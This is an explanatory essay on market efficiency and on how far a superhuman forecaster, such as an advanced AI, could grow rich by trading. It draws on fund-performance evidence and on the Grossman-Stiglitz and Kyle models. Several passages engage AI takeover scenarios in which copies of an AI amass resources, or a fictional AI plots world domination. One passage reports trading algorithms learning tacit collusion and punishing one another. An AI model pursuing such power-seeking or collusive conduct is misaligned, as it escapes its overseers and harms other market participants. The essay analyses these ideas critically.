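# Market efficiency as a limit on getting rich through superior prediction

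## The argument and the terms needed to follow it

Market efficiency is the extent to which the prices of shares, bonds and other traded assets already reflect what people know about them. Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the idea its standard form in a 1970 review, and most of the debate since then has been about human investors. The idea is also relevant to a recurring claim in writing about advanced AI, that a machine much better than humans at forecasting could turn a small stake into decisive wealth within months or a few years by trading on its forecasts and reinvesting the profits.

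### The claim and the usual reply

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in a social media post that the easiest fast money from a superhuman AI "would be in the financial markets, almost by definition". He argued that the first lab to build one would therefore keep it secret for as long as possible, since trading would make more money than selling access to the model. *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (gentic.news, 2026) reproduced the post.

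Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a looser promise in 2019, when the company had no revenue and no plan for any. According to AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024), he told an audience that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". The audience laughed, but he was serious. He did not mention trading, so his claim was only that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to make money.

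Others expect the AI itself to earn the money. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level system, some with the skills of quantitative traders. He finds it hard to say how fast they would make money in markets but thinks it quite possible that they would amass huge resources quickly. An undated essay, *The Awakening Marketplace*, offers a human precedent in James Simons, whose firm ran the Medallion fund. Trading with computers, he earned an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007, but this is less than a doubling in two years, far short of the growth the claim needs.

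A forum exchange shows most clearly how much growth the argument requires. *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over the World* is a short story in which an AI called Pinky explains to its owner why world domination will take at least 15 years. Pinky says the stock market will help, but it is "not that inefficient" and the pair have little money to start with, so selling software, books and call-centre work will bring in more. A commenter objected that this underrates trading, because a good general AI could perhaps make 2% a day by anticipating what other market participants will do, but gave no derivation for the figure. A reply accepted the figure for a small account but doubted it for a large one.

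The standard rebuttal to the idea of getting rich through superior prediction is that markets are too competitive and too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are prominent in warning about superintelligence, explain the first point in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*. Suppose nobody in finance had heard of Super Mario and Nintendo shares sold for a dollar. The first hedge fund to find out would rush to buy, which would push the price up. Trading on a piece of knowledge uses up the profit in it. Since thousands of well-funded traders are looking for such knowledge, someone has almost always traded on it already.

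The other half of the argument, from the forum thread, is that a correct prediction can earn only a limited amount. If a drug company's shares trade at $10 and an analyst works out that they will reach $20 when trial results appear, only so many shares are on sale between those two prices. A defender of the 2% figure answered that a machine can add computing power and look for one mispriced share after another, in a way that a hedge fund with ten employees cannot. Another commenter thought the profits would continue until other people became afraid to trade at all. So the disagreement is mostly about how many errors prices contain, how much money can be invested in each before the price corrects, and how soon new ones appear.

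### Shares, short sales, leverage, options and the order book

A share is a small part-ownership of a company, and its price is whatever a buyer and a seller last agreed on. That price depends on what they expect the share to be worth later. Suppose a drug company's shares will be worth $20 if its trial succeeds and $5 if it fails. Leaving aside interest and any reward for risk, a price of $10 implies a one-in-three chance of success, because a third of $20 plus two thirds of $5 is $10. In this sense a share price is a forecast, and a trader profits by making a more accurate one.

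A trader who expects the trial to fail can sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it for $10, and later buying a share to return to the lender. If the trial fails, the repurchase costs $5 and the short seller keeps $5, less the lender's fee. If it succeeds, the repurchase costs $20 and the short seller loses $10. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no cap on the share price.

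Leverage means taking positions larger than one's own capital, by borrowing or by using derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). A trader with $1,000 who borrows another $4,000 can buy 500 of these shares. If the price rises 10%, the shares are worth $5,500, and the trader has $1,500 after repaying the loan, a gain of 50%. A 10% fall loses half of the trader's money, and a 20% fall loses all of it.

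Options are derivatives that magnify gains and losses in a similar way. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price up to a fixed date; a put option gives the right to sell. A call on the drug company at $11 pays $9 if the trial succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a one-in-three chance of success, it should cost about $3. The buyer then triples their money if the trial succeeds and loses all of it if it fails, whereas a shareholder would double their money or lose half.

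On an exchange, these trades take place through an order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the lowest offers to sell the drug company's shares are 1,000 at $10.00, 1,000 at $10.50 and 1,000 at $11.00, and the highest bid is $9.90. The quoted price of $10.00 applies only to small purchases, such as a single share. A buyer who wants 3,000 shares at once must accept all three offers and pay $31,500, an average of $10.50 a share.

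### Edge, alpha and the Sharpe ratio

Three measures describe how well a trader does. The first is edge, the expected gain per dollar of a trade, before trading costs, that comes from having a better estimate than the one the price implies. If a forecaster has good reason to put the drug trial's chance of success at 60%, the share is worth $14 on average (60% of $20 plus 40% of $5). Buying it at $10 gives an edge of 40 cents per dollar. An accurate forecast gives no edge if the price already reflects it. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance at one in three therefore has no edge, because the $10 price implies the same chance.

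Alpha, measured after the fact, is the return above what the risks taken would normally earn. Suppose a fund gained 12% in a year when safe government bills paid 4% and the share market gained 9%. The fund tends to move 1.2 times as much as the market. By the simplest standard model, a fund with that much market risk should have earned 4% plus 1.2 times the market's 5% gain over bills, or 10%. The fund's alpha is the remaining 2%.

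An investment's Sharpe ratio is its yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by its yearly volatility, which is the typical size of its swings around the average. If the risk-free rate is 4%, a fund that returns 12% with volatility of 16% has a ratio of 8 divided by 16, or 0.5. A fund that returns 8% with volatility of 2% has a ratio of 2. An investor who could borrow at the risk-free rate and put four times their own money into the second fund would earn 20% with volatility of 8%, a higher return than the first fund's at half the volatility.

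### What the efficient market hypothesis asserts

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so that using it brings no reliable alpha. Fama, in *My Life in Finance*, states the condition precisely. Take the return on an asset and subtract the return that investors require for waiting and for bearing risk. Given past information, the expected value of what remains is zero:

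E[ actual return − required return | information ] = 0

Prices can still be badly wrong under this definition, because the hypothesis rules out only errors that a trader could predict from the information the definition conditions on.

Fama's 1970 review sorted tests of market efficiency by the information that prices are assumed to reflect, a scheme that the encyclopedia article *Efficient-market hypothesis* summarizes. In the weak form, that information is the record of past prices, so studying charts brings no alpha. The semi-strong form adds everything public, such as company accounts, news and patent filings. The strong form adds private information, and if it held, even an executive who had seen the unpublished trial results could not profit from them.

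Different versions of the AI argument conflict with different forms of market efficiency. One commenter in the forum thread imagined a machine that uses data from Google, Facebook or an intelligence agency to find out who is in a drug trial and how they are faring. Only the strong form implies that the machine could not profit from this private information, although the law might also prevent it from doing so. The more usual claim, that a machine could profit by understanding public information better than others do, contradicts the semi-strong form.

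It is less clear whether it contradicts the reasoning behind that form. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* derives efficiency from competition: if a price does not reflect a signal of higher future value, rival traders buy until it does. This reasoning applies to signals that those traders can detect. *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026), a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, interprets the hypothesis as allowing systematic outperformance by those with superior information or a willingness to take more risk. If an inference that no human could draw from public documents counts as superior information, the hypothesis allows the machine to outperform systematically. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly speak of relative efficiency, in which a price is efficient for a trader who cannot predict its errors.

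Any test of market efficiency faces what Fama named the joint-hypothesis problem. The required return in the formula is not observable, so a researcher has to take it from a model of risk, and every test of efficiency also tests that model. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates this with the capital asset pricing model, the simple standard model behind the 10% figure above, which ties a security's expected return only to its sensitivity to the market as a whole. Researchers have found returns that are inconsistent with that model and efficient prices both holding, but they cannot tell from this alone whether prices are wrong, the model is wrong, or both are. The fund with 2% of alpha may have found real pricing errors. It may instead have held small, fragile companies whose risk the model leaves out, in which case a fuller model would set its required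 return at 12% and its alpha at zero. Models of asset prices also depend on the idea of efficiency, since almost all of them assume efficient markets, as Fama remarked in *Fama Interview in FAJ* (2015).

This matters less for the AI claim than for ordinary fund managers, because no plausible model of risk would explain a steady gain of 2% a day. It matters more when the gains are small or the record is short, since a trader who sells insurance against crashes can also show smooth profits for years before a crash.

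### From edge to wealth

The profit on a trade follows from three quantities:

profit = (edge − trading cost) × amount traded

The forecaster who values the drug company at $14 has an edge of 40% over the first price on the screen, $10. Buying 3,000 shares costs 5% more than the $30,000 they would cost at that price, so the expected profit is 35% of $30,000, or $10,500. If the forecaster keeps buying, and another 1,000 shares are on offer at every further 50 cents, the expected profit on each batch shrinks until it reaches zero at $14. The total expected profit, including that on the first 3,000 shares, is $18,000. A trader with a billion dollars and the same forecast could expect no more than that from this pricing error.

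Compounding is what turns modest gains into a fortune, and it requires the amount traded to grow along with the trader's wealth. If the whole stake goes to work every day at the same net gain, wealth after a number of trading days is the starting stake times (1 + edge − trading cost) raised to that number. A year has about 252 trading days. Even gains with no losing days would give these results:

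| Net gain per day | Growth in one year | $1 million after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3-fold | $2.1 million |
| 0.5% | 3.5-fold | $43 million |
| 1% | 12-fold | $1.85 billion |
| 2% | 147-fold | $3.2 trillion |

The commenter's 2% a day thus multiplies a stake about 150-fold in a year and turns a millionaire into a trillionaire in under three years. The table also shows how sensitive the result is to trading costs. If they halve a 2% edge, the trader has a twelfth as much money after one year as without them, and less than a thousandth as much after three.

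A limit on the amount traded reduces the gains as much. Suppose the trader still earns 2% a day, but the strategy has a capacity of $100 million, meaning that capital beyond that amount earns nothing extra. A stake of $1 million reaches the limit after 233 trading days. From then on the trader makes $2 million a day, so the fortune grows linearly instead of exponentially. After three years it is about $1.1 billion instead of $3.2 trillion.

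## How often anyone beats the market

The first term in the profit formula is edge. The longest public record of who has had an edge comes from mutual funds, which pool savers' money and publish their returns. Active funds choose shares to try to beat the market, while index funds hold everything on a list such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. As early as 1933, the economist Alfred Cowles examined the best individual forecasting records of his day and concluded that they were probably due to chance, as Ganti (2026) recounts in *Measuring the Managers*.

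### Mutual funds against the market

In *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, Jensen (1968) used the capital asset pricing model to estimate the alphas of 115 American funds from 10 to 20 yearly returns each. After expenses, the average alpha was −1.1% a year, and 76 funds had a negative alpha. When Jensen added back all expenses except brokerage commissions, the average was still −0.4%. Only three funds had a positive alpha that was statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the five or six expected by luck if no manager had any skill.

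Jensen's test could not have detected a small amount of skill. The standard error of a fund's alpha, which measures how far chance is likely to move the estimate, was typically between one and three percentage points a year. A manager who really added 1% a year would usually have looked no different from the rest.

Later data, covering many more funds, come from SPIVA, a regular scorecard published by S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns fees from index funds and so has an interest in the result. Edwards explains in *SPIVA By the Numbers* that the scorecard includes every active fund on sale at the start of a period and counts a fund as a winner only if it survives to the end and beats its index. By this measure, 79% of active funds investing in large American companies fell behind the S&P 500 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, 67% fell behind even though conditions favoured stock pickers,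 according to Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*. A majority of these funds beat the index in only three of the scorecard's 25 full years. Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that over the 20 years to 2025, 95% of all American share funds fell behind a broad index and fewer than half survived.

These counts make active management look worse than it was for the average dollar invested, because they give small and large funds equal weight. Over the same 20 years, the average fund trailed the index by 2.59% a year, but the average weighted by fund assets trailed it by only 1.47%.

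Active investors as a group must trail the market after costs. All investors together own the market, and index investors earn its return, so active investors must also earn it on average before costs, and one can beat the market only if others trail it. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found nearly this result in American funds from 1984 to 2006. The average dollar invested had an alpha within 0.2% of zero before fees and around −1% after them. An average near zero could still include some very good managers and some very bad ones, so the harder problem is to tell whether the winners had skill.

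### How long a winning streak luck can produce

Suppose 10,000 managers choose shares by tossing coins, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. The chance of beating it ten years in a row is 1 in 1,024, so about ten of the managers should do so. Their yearly results would not distinguish them from managers with talent.

The expected number of perfect records depends heavily on the chance of winning each year and on how many periods one searches. Fees push that chance below one half, and at 35% a year the expected number of perfect decades among 10,000 managers falls to 0.3. Bill Miller's fund, Legg Mason Value Trust, beat the S&P 500 in each of the 15 years from 1991 to 2005, then lost more than half its value in 2008. Among 10,000 coin-tossers, the expected number who would win in every year from 1991 to 2005 is 0.3, which seems to favour skill. But if all of them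 had 40-year careers and any 15-year streak would have made them famous, about four such streaks should occur.

It is reasonable to reject luck as the explanation for a record if chance would have less than a 5% probability of producing even one such record among all 10,000 managers. Over a fixed period with even odds of winning each time, that takes 18 straight wins, since 10,000 divided by 2 to the 18th power is about 0.04.

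Counting wins ignores how large they were. The t-statistic, which is an average gain divided by its standard error, takes account of size. For a fund with no exposure to the market as a whole:

t-statistic = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

With 10,000 managers, the same 5% cut-off requires a t-statistic of about 4.4. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need 78 years to reach it, compared with about 20 years for a ratio of 1 and about five for a ratio of 2. A trader whose daily returns averaged 2%, with a standard deviation of 2%, would reach it in 20 trading days. Luck could therefore explain a good decade at a mutual fund, but it is unlikely to explain the kind of gains that the AI argument assumes. Sellers of crash insurance are again the exception, because a seller who makes money in 95% of years has a 60% chance of going a decade without a loss, even with no skill.

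In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues tracked the 334 large-company funds that were in the top half of their category in 2021. Only 15 stayed there in each of the next four years, fewer than the 21 expected by chance. Yet of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about double the 25% expected by chance. Neither result is much evidence about skill, because funds with similar holdings win and lose together. Of the large-company funds in the worst quarter for 2020 to 2022, 49% were in the best quarter for the following three years. A change in which kinds of company did well explains this more easily than a sudden change in the fund managers' skill.

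### Separating luck from skill

Fama and French used simulation to account for shared luck. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, which gave them funds with realistic ups and downs but no skill. They then drew months at random, using the same months for every fund so that the funds still rose and fell together, and re-estimated every alpha. After 10,000 repetitions, they knew how good the best funds would look through luck alone.

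After fees, few funds did well enough to suggest that their managers could cover their costs. Before fees, the best funds did better, and the worst did worse, than luck alone would predict. These results fit a bell curve of true alphas centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.25% a year. On that curve, about one manager in six adds more than 1.25% a year, and about one in 44 adds more than 2.5%. Even at 2.5% a year, an investor's money would take 28 years to double relative to the market.

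Kosowski and colleagues had used a similar method in 2006 and found that a substantial fraction of funds had skill. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) added funds with known skill to simulated data and checked whether each method detected them. The Fama and French version often missed them. A simulated run might include only 11 months of returns for a fund with a 23-month history, and so short a record can produce a huge t-statistic by chance, which leads the method to overestimate how much luck can explain. The Kosowski version detected skill where there was none. With corrections, the evidence fell between the two original conclusions.

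Other methods have had the same problem. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimated that 75.4% of funds had just enough skill to cover their costs. But *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) found that the 2010 paper's method would classify 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% as having zero alpha.

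Alpha may also be the wrong measure of skill, because it ignores fund size. A manager who earns an extra 10% on $10 million makes $1 million, while one who earns an extra 1% on $1 billion makes $10 million. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2013) therefore measured skill in dollars taken from the market. The average fund took about $2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted up to ten years. Investors sent more money to the better managers. This is a good reason to think that low alphas understate skill, though the sums are still not large.

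### How fast prices absorb news

Event studies test efficiency more directly, by measuring how prices react to a particular kind of news. The researcher collects many instances of an event, such as a profit announcement, and subtracts the part of each share's return that the market's movement would explain. The remainder is called the abnormal return. Averaging abnormal returns across companies for each day before and after the event cancels out most unrelated news. If prices adjust to the news at once, the running total of these averages jumps when the news arrives and then stays flat.

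Fama, Fisher and colleagues established the method in *The Adjustment of Stock Prices to New Information* (1969), which examined 940 stock splits between 1927 and 1959. A split divides each share into several. It does not make a company more valuable, but it often precedes a higher dividend. The shares had risen unusually fast in the months before the split, but afterwards they did no better than the market on average, so buying after a split gave investors no advantage on average.

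*Market Efficiency in Real Time* (Busse and Green, 2002) measured how quickly share prices reacted to analysts' views broadcast on the television channel CNBC during trading hours. Prices began to move within seconds and reflected favourable reports within a minute. Unfavourable reports took about 15 minutes, perhaps because selling short costs more than buying. Viewers who bought within 15 seconds of some favourable reports made a small profit.

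A price that jumps within seconds can still jump too far or not far enough. Event studies reveal the error only if the price later corrects in a predictable way.

### Drift, value and momentum

An easy calculation using public information can sometimes predict stock returns. Bernard and Thomas, in *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* (1989), compared companies' quarterly profits from 1974 to 1986 with a simple forecast based on past profits. They then simulated buying the tenth of companies that most exceeded the forecast and selling short the tenth that fell furthest below it. Over the 60 trading days after the announcements, this earned about 4.2% before costs, or about 18% a year. Researchers call this an anomaly, meaning a predictable return that the standard models of risk do not explain.

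The drift looks more like a mistake by investors than a reward for risk, because the profit from trading on it was fairly steady and part of it came in the few days around the next earnings announcement. A good quarter tends to be followed by another, and investors seemed surprised when it was. Trading costs probably kept others from correcting the mistake, especially in small companies.

Value and momentum are two larger anomalies, which Fama and French used as benchmarks for the funds they studied. The value strategy buys shares whose price is low relative to the company's net assets in its accounts and sells short those whose price is high. The momentum strategy buys shares that have done well over roughly the past year, leaving out the latest month, and sells short those that have done badly. From 1984 to 2006, value earned 0.40% a month and momentum 0.79%, before trading costs. These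 returns imply Sharpe ratios of about 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the market.

Momentum also accounts for some apparent skill. *Hot Hands in Mutual Funds* (1990) reported that growth funds with a good year between 1974 and 1987 tended to have another. Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997) traced most of this persistence to the funds' holdings of stocks that had recently done well, which kept rising for a while regardless of who owned them.

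In their 2010 paper, Fama and French take no side on whether the returns to value and momentum strategies reward risk or come from other investors' mistakes. They had earlier argued that cheap companies are often in distress, so investors require a higher return to own them. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, in *Contrarian Investment, Extrapolation, and Risk* (1994), argued that investors expect past growth to continue for longer than it does and overpay for it. For momentum, the usual behavioural explanation is that investors react slowly to news or chase recent gains. But momentum can also bring enormous losses. Daniel and Moskowitz, in *Momentum Crashes* (2016), found that in the spring of 2009 the worst past performers, which the strategy shorts, rose 163% in three months, while the best rose 8%.

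### How many anomalies are real

The third explanation is data mining. Researchers have tried thousands of ways to sort shares, and at the usual 5% standard about one useless rule in 20 will appear to work. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016) that a new anomaly should need a t-statistic above 3 instead of the customary 2. They judged between 80 and 158 of the 296 published findings that had passed the usual test to be false, depending on the statistical correction.

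Hou, Xue and Zhang, in *Replicating Anomalies* (2020), retested 452 anomalies and found that 65% failed even the customary test of statistical significance. Their main change was to weight shares by company size. The smallest companies make up about 60% of American listed shares by number but only around 3% by value, and many anomalies had depended on them. Investors can put little money into such shares, which limits how rich anyone could get from those anomalies.

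Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen reached a much more favourable result in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023). They examined 153 anomalies, put the replication rate at 82% and found similar patterns across 93 countries. They left out strategies that the original researchers had never claimed were significant, adjusted returns for market risk and limited the weight of the largest companies. They also used a statistical model in which evidence for one anomaly counts as evidence for related ones.

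The two replication rates measure different things, and the lower one is more relevant to a trader investing a large fortune. The international evidence makes it hard to dismiss value and momentum as accidents of American data. But even a real pattern can earn little money, and many anomalies have weakened since publication.

All of this evidence comes from human traders using the tools of their time. The fund managers Jensen studied worked when American brokers still charged fixed commissions, and the funds of the 1980s and 1990s had no software that could read every company's accounts. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the studies measure efficiency relative to those traders at those costs. The profit figures behind the drift that Bernard and Thomas found were public, but for 60 trading days prices did not fully reflect them.

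## What private knowledge is worth when others can read the price

Before fees, some fund managers beat the market by more than would be expected from luck, but few beat it by enough to cover their costs. Grossman and Stiglitz predicted something like this in 1980, when they argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices must stay wrong by enough for investors to recover the cost of the research that corrects them.

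### Why prices cannot reveal everything

If prices revealed everything that research could uncover, traders could learn the results for free by looking at the price, so nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, prices would reveal nothing, and the first trader to do some would make money. So when research costs money, the market cannot settle at either extreme. Fama had listed free information as a sufficient condition for prices to reflect everything, and Grossman and Stiglitz argued that it is also necessary.

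Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset pays θ + ε, where θ is the part that research can uncover and ε is the part that nobody can predict. Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c. The others see only the price, but they know from experience how prices relate to later payoffs, and they use this to estimate θ. They cannot work it out exactly, because the supply of the asset varies at random and they do not observe it. A high price may mean that informed traders have good news, or only that little of the asset is on sale. The price therefore reveals a blurred version of θ:

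θ − (a × σ_ε² ÷ share of traders who are informed) × (supply − average supply)

Here a is the traders' aversion to risk and σ_ε² is the variance of ε. The blur shrinks when more traders are informed or when those traders are willing to bet more on what they know.

Traders buy research until the informed and the uninformed are equally well off. If some traders but not all end up informed, and all have the simple attitude to risk that the model assumes, this happens when:

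standard deviation of payoff given the price ÷ standard deviation of payoff given θ = e^(a × c)

Suppose the payoff has a standard deviation of $10, which research would reduce to $5. Suppose also that each trader would pay about $500 to avoid a coin toss for $10,000, which makes a equal to 1/100,000. If the research costs $9,500, the right side of the equation is 1.10, so a trader who sees only the price faces a standard deviation of $5.50. Seeing the price therefore removes 93% of the variance that the research would remove. If the research costs $19,000, that share falls to 85%.

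Cheaper research leads to more informed traders and more accurate prices. Better research also makes prices more accurate, but it can reduce the number of traders who buy it, because the others learn more from the price for free. More noise in the supply leads more traders to buy research, and in this model the additional informed traders exactly cancel the effect of the noise on the accuracy of prices. As the noise shrinks towards zero, so do the share of informed traders and the amount of trading. If there is no noise and research is cheap enough to be worth buying, the market has no equilibrium.

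Grossman and Stiglitz called the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". It means prices always contain some errors, but finding them earns no more than a fair return on the cost. This conclusion assumes that every trader can buy the same knowledge at the same cost. It does not limit what a forecaster could earn from knowledge that nobody else can buy.

### The profit of a single informed trader

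Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out what such exclusive knowledge is worth. In the model, an informed trader knows a share's future value, v, exactly. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and a market maker takes the other side of everyone's orders.

Everyone except the informed trader expects the share's value, v, to be p₀, with a standard deviation of σ_v. The noise traders' net order, u, averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ_u. v and u follow bell curves and are independent. The informed trader chooses an order, x, without knowing u. The market maker sees only the total, x + u, and competition forces it to set the price at the share's expected value given that total.

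The solution takes three steps. First, suppose the price rises in proportion to the total order:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

The price-impact coefficient, λ, is the number of dollars that each extra share ordered adds to the price. Second, find the informed trader's best order. Noise orders average zero, so the expected profit is:

x × (v − p₀ − λx)

Profit is greatest when x = (v − p₀) / (2λ). Beyond that point, an extra share earns less than it adds to the cost of the others.

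Third, find the λ that makes the market maker's price correct on average. The best estimate of v from the total order has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the total order. Given the informed trader's strategy, that slope is:

λ = (σ_v² / 2λ) ÷ (σ_v² / 4λ² + σ_u²)

Multiplying out leaves λ²σ_u² = σ_v² / 4. The price impact, the informed trader's order and the average profit are therefore:

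λ = σ_v / 2σ_u

x = (σ_u / σ_v) × (v − p₀)

expected profit = σ_v × σ_u / 2

Suppose a share trades at $50, σ_v is $4 and σ_u is 100,000 shares. Then λ is $0.00002, so an order for 1,000 shares raises the price by two cents. If the informed trader knows the share is worth $56, the best order is 150,000 shares. This raises the expected price to $53, halfway to the true value, and the expected profit is $3 a share, or $450,000. An order half as large would earn $337,500 on average, and one twice as large would earn nothing on average because it would raise the expected price to $56.

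The actual profit depends on the noise traders. If they sell 120,000 shares, the price rises only to $50.60 and the informed trader makes $810,000. If they buy 120,000, the price rises to $55.40 and the profit is $90,000. The profit averages $4 × 100,000 / 2, or $200,000, over everything the trader might learn about the share.

### Why perfect knowledge earns a limited amount

All of this money comes from the noise traders, since the market maker breaks even on average. When noise traders buy 100,000 shares, they push the price up by $2 although the share's value hasn't changed, so they overpay by $200,000. If nobody traded for reasons unrelated to value, even a trader who knew the share's exact value could not profit from knowing it.

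The noise traders also hide the informed trader's orders. Their orders and the informed trader's have the same standard deviation, 100,000 shares, so the market maker cannot tell whether a large order reflects private information. It therefore moves the price far enough to break even across both possibilities. On average, the price then reflects half of the informed trader's private information, measured by variance.

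As with the mispriced drug company, extra wealth does not increase the trader's profit once the trader can afford the best order. If a new piece of news of this size arrived every week, the informed trader would make the same average of $10.4 million from the share each year.

Better forecasts also have a limited effect. Suppose the trader has only an estimate of the share's value. The same derivation applies with the estimate in place of v, and the expected profit becomes:

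correlation between estimate and value × σ_v × σ_u / 2

An estimate that explains 1% of the variance in value has a correlation of 0.1 with value, so trading on it earns $20,000 in the example, a tenth of the profit from perfect knowledge. A human analyst who already explained a quarter of the variance could at most double their profit by predicting better.

The informed trader can earn more by trading gradually. Every share in a single order costs the final price, whereas splitting the order lets the trader buy the first shares before the price has risen much. Kyle found that continuous trading doubles the expected profit to σ_v × σ_u, or $400,000 in the example, where σ_u now measures noise trading over the whole period. By the end of the period, the price reflects everything the trader knew.

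This doubling requires secrecy. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, describes a version of the model by Huddart, Hughes and Levine in which the trader must disclose each trade before making the next. Disclosing a trade based only on v would reveal v, so the trader adds random purchases and sales to most orders, and total profit falls back to σ_v × σ_u / 2.

### Several traders with the same knowledge

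Kyle's informed trader has a monopoly. If N traders all know v and each places one order without coordinating, the same method gives a combined profit of σ_v × σ_u × √N / (N + 1). For the $50 share, this gives:

| Informed traders | Combined profit | Profit of each | Share of their knowledge revealed by the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $189,000 | $94,000 | 67% |
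| 10 | $115,000 | $11,500 | 91% |
| 100 | $40,000 | $400 | 99% |

Each trader considers how their order affects the price they pay, but not how it affects the price the others pay. Together they therefore trade more than a single trader with the same information would, and reveal more of what they know through the price.

Having time to trade makes this worse. A monopolist can double the profit by trading gradually, but if a trader with rivals waits, the rivals will already have moved the price. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that informed traders with the same knowledge reveal most of it very rapidly. As the time between auctions shrinks to zero, they reveal all of it immediately, which leaves almost no profit even if there are only two of them.

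The table also shows how Grossman and Stiglitz's argument works when traders account for their own price impact. If learning v costs $11,000, ten traders can cover the cost, but an eleventh would reduce each trader's profit to about $10,000. If the cost falls to $400, 99 traders will pay it, and combined profit before research costs falls from $115,000 to $40,000. Cheaper research makes one trader rich only if no other trader can get it at the lower cost.

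Rivals reduce a trader's profit less if they know different things. Vives describes a model by Foster and Viswanathan in which each trader has a different imperfect signal of the share's value. In *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*, Choi and Larsen (2026) proved that this model has an equilibrium, which had been an open problem. In Foster and Viswanathan's simulated examples, the less the signals had in common, the less the price revealed. Each trader held back, hoping the others would reveal something first. A forecaster with unusual insights should therefore keep more of the monopoly profit than one who reaches the same conclusions as everyone else.

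Traders might also avoid competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market similar to Kyle's in which several informed traders were simple learning algorithms. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and they made higher profits. When noise was low and many investors did not respond to information, the algorithms sustained this by trading aggressively for a while after a suspicious price movement, to punish one another. In noisier markets, bad luck led them to abandon aggressive trading and wrongly treat it as unprofitable. But collusion can raise the traders' combined profit only as high as a perfect cartel's, so it does not remove the limit on a lone trader.

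### Changing the assumptions

Kyle's market maker knows how much the informed trader is likely to know. A real market maker might not know this about the first forecaster far above human level. Suppose it thinks the forecaster's private knowledge about the $50 share has a standard deviation of 40 cents, when the true figure is $4. It will set λ ten times too low, and the forecaster's expected profit will be $2 million instead of $200,000. Noise traders will lose $20,000 of this, and the market maker will lose the rest.

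Such a mistake is unlikely to last. To make the $2 million, the forecaster must place orders typically ten times the size of the noise traders', which are then too small to hide the forecaster's. A market maker that keeps losing money after unusually large orders will raise λ or stop trading. The forecaster could delay this by placing smaller orders, but would make less money on each. Ignorance among market makers therefore raises the limit for a while, and the increase could be large if the forecaster exploits many markets at once before the market makers adjust.

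A market maker that is too cautious reduces the informed trader's expected profit, which falls to $100,000 if the market maker believes the standard deviation is $8. Weak competition between market makers can also shift money from the informed trader to them. In the model in *Strategic Insider Trading Equilibrium with a Non-fiduciary Market Maker* (2019), market makers can profit from their position and may earn more than a trader with perfect information.

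Another assumption is that noise traders keep trading however much they lose. In the example, they lose an average of about $2.50 on each share they trade, or 5% of its price. Some would probably trade less, which would lower the limit. If σ_u falls by half, so does the informed trader's profit. λ doubles, so the remaining noise traders lose as much per share as before, on average. If losses of that size drove the first ones away, they may drive away others too, until the market closes and the informed trader's profits end.

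Other investors may add to those profits. The simulations by Dou and colleagues include investors who buy when the price falls below its usual level and sell when it rises above, regardless of news. They might be pension funds hedging a risk, or individuals who trade on price patterns. When they sell to an informed buyer, the price rises more slowly, which raises the limit. A trader can also wait for periods of unusually heavy noise trading.

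Finally, Kyle's model has only one risky asset. If the forecaster has independent knowledge about the shares of 100 companies like the one in the example, the expected profit is 100 times as large, or $20 million. Spreading trades across many companies is the most important way around the limit on profit from a single one, and it favours a machine that can study every company at once.

Knowledge about related shares is worth less, because market makers can learn about one share from orders for another. *The Multivariate Kyle model* (García del Molino, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) solves the model for many correlated assets. To stay hidden, the informed trader has to match the noise traders' usual combinations of purchases and sales, as well as the size of their orders. If a single piece of news, such as a change in interest rates, determines the value of all 100 shares, and noise trading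 in each is independent, the solution implies a profit of only ten times the amount for one share, or $2 million. The informed trader would make more if market makers watched only the orders for their own share.

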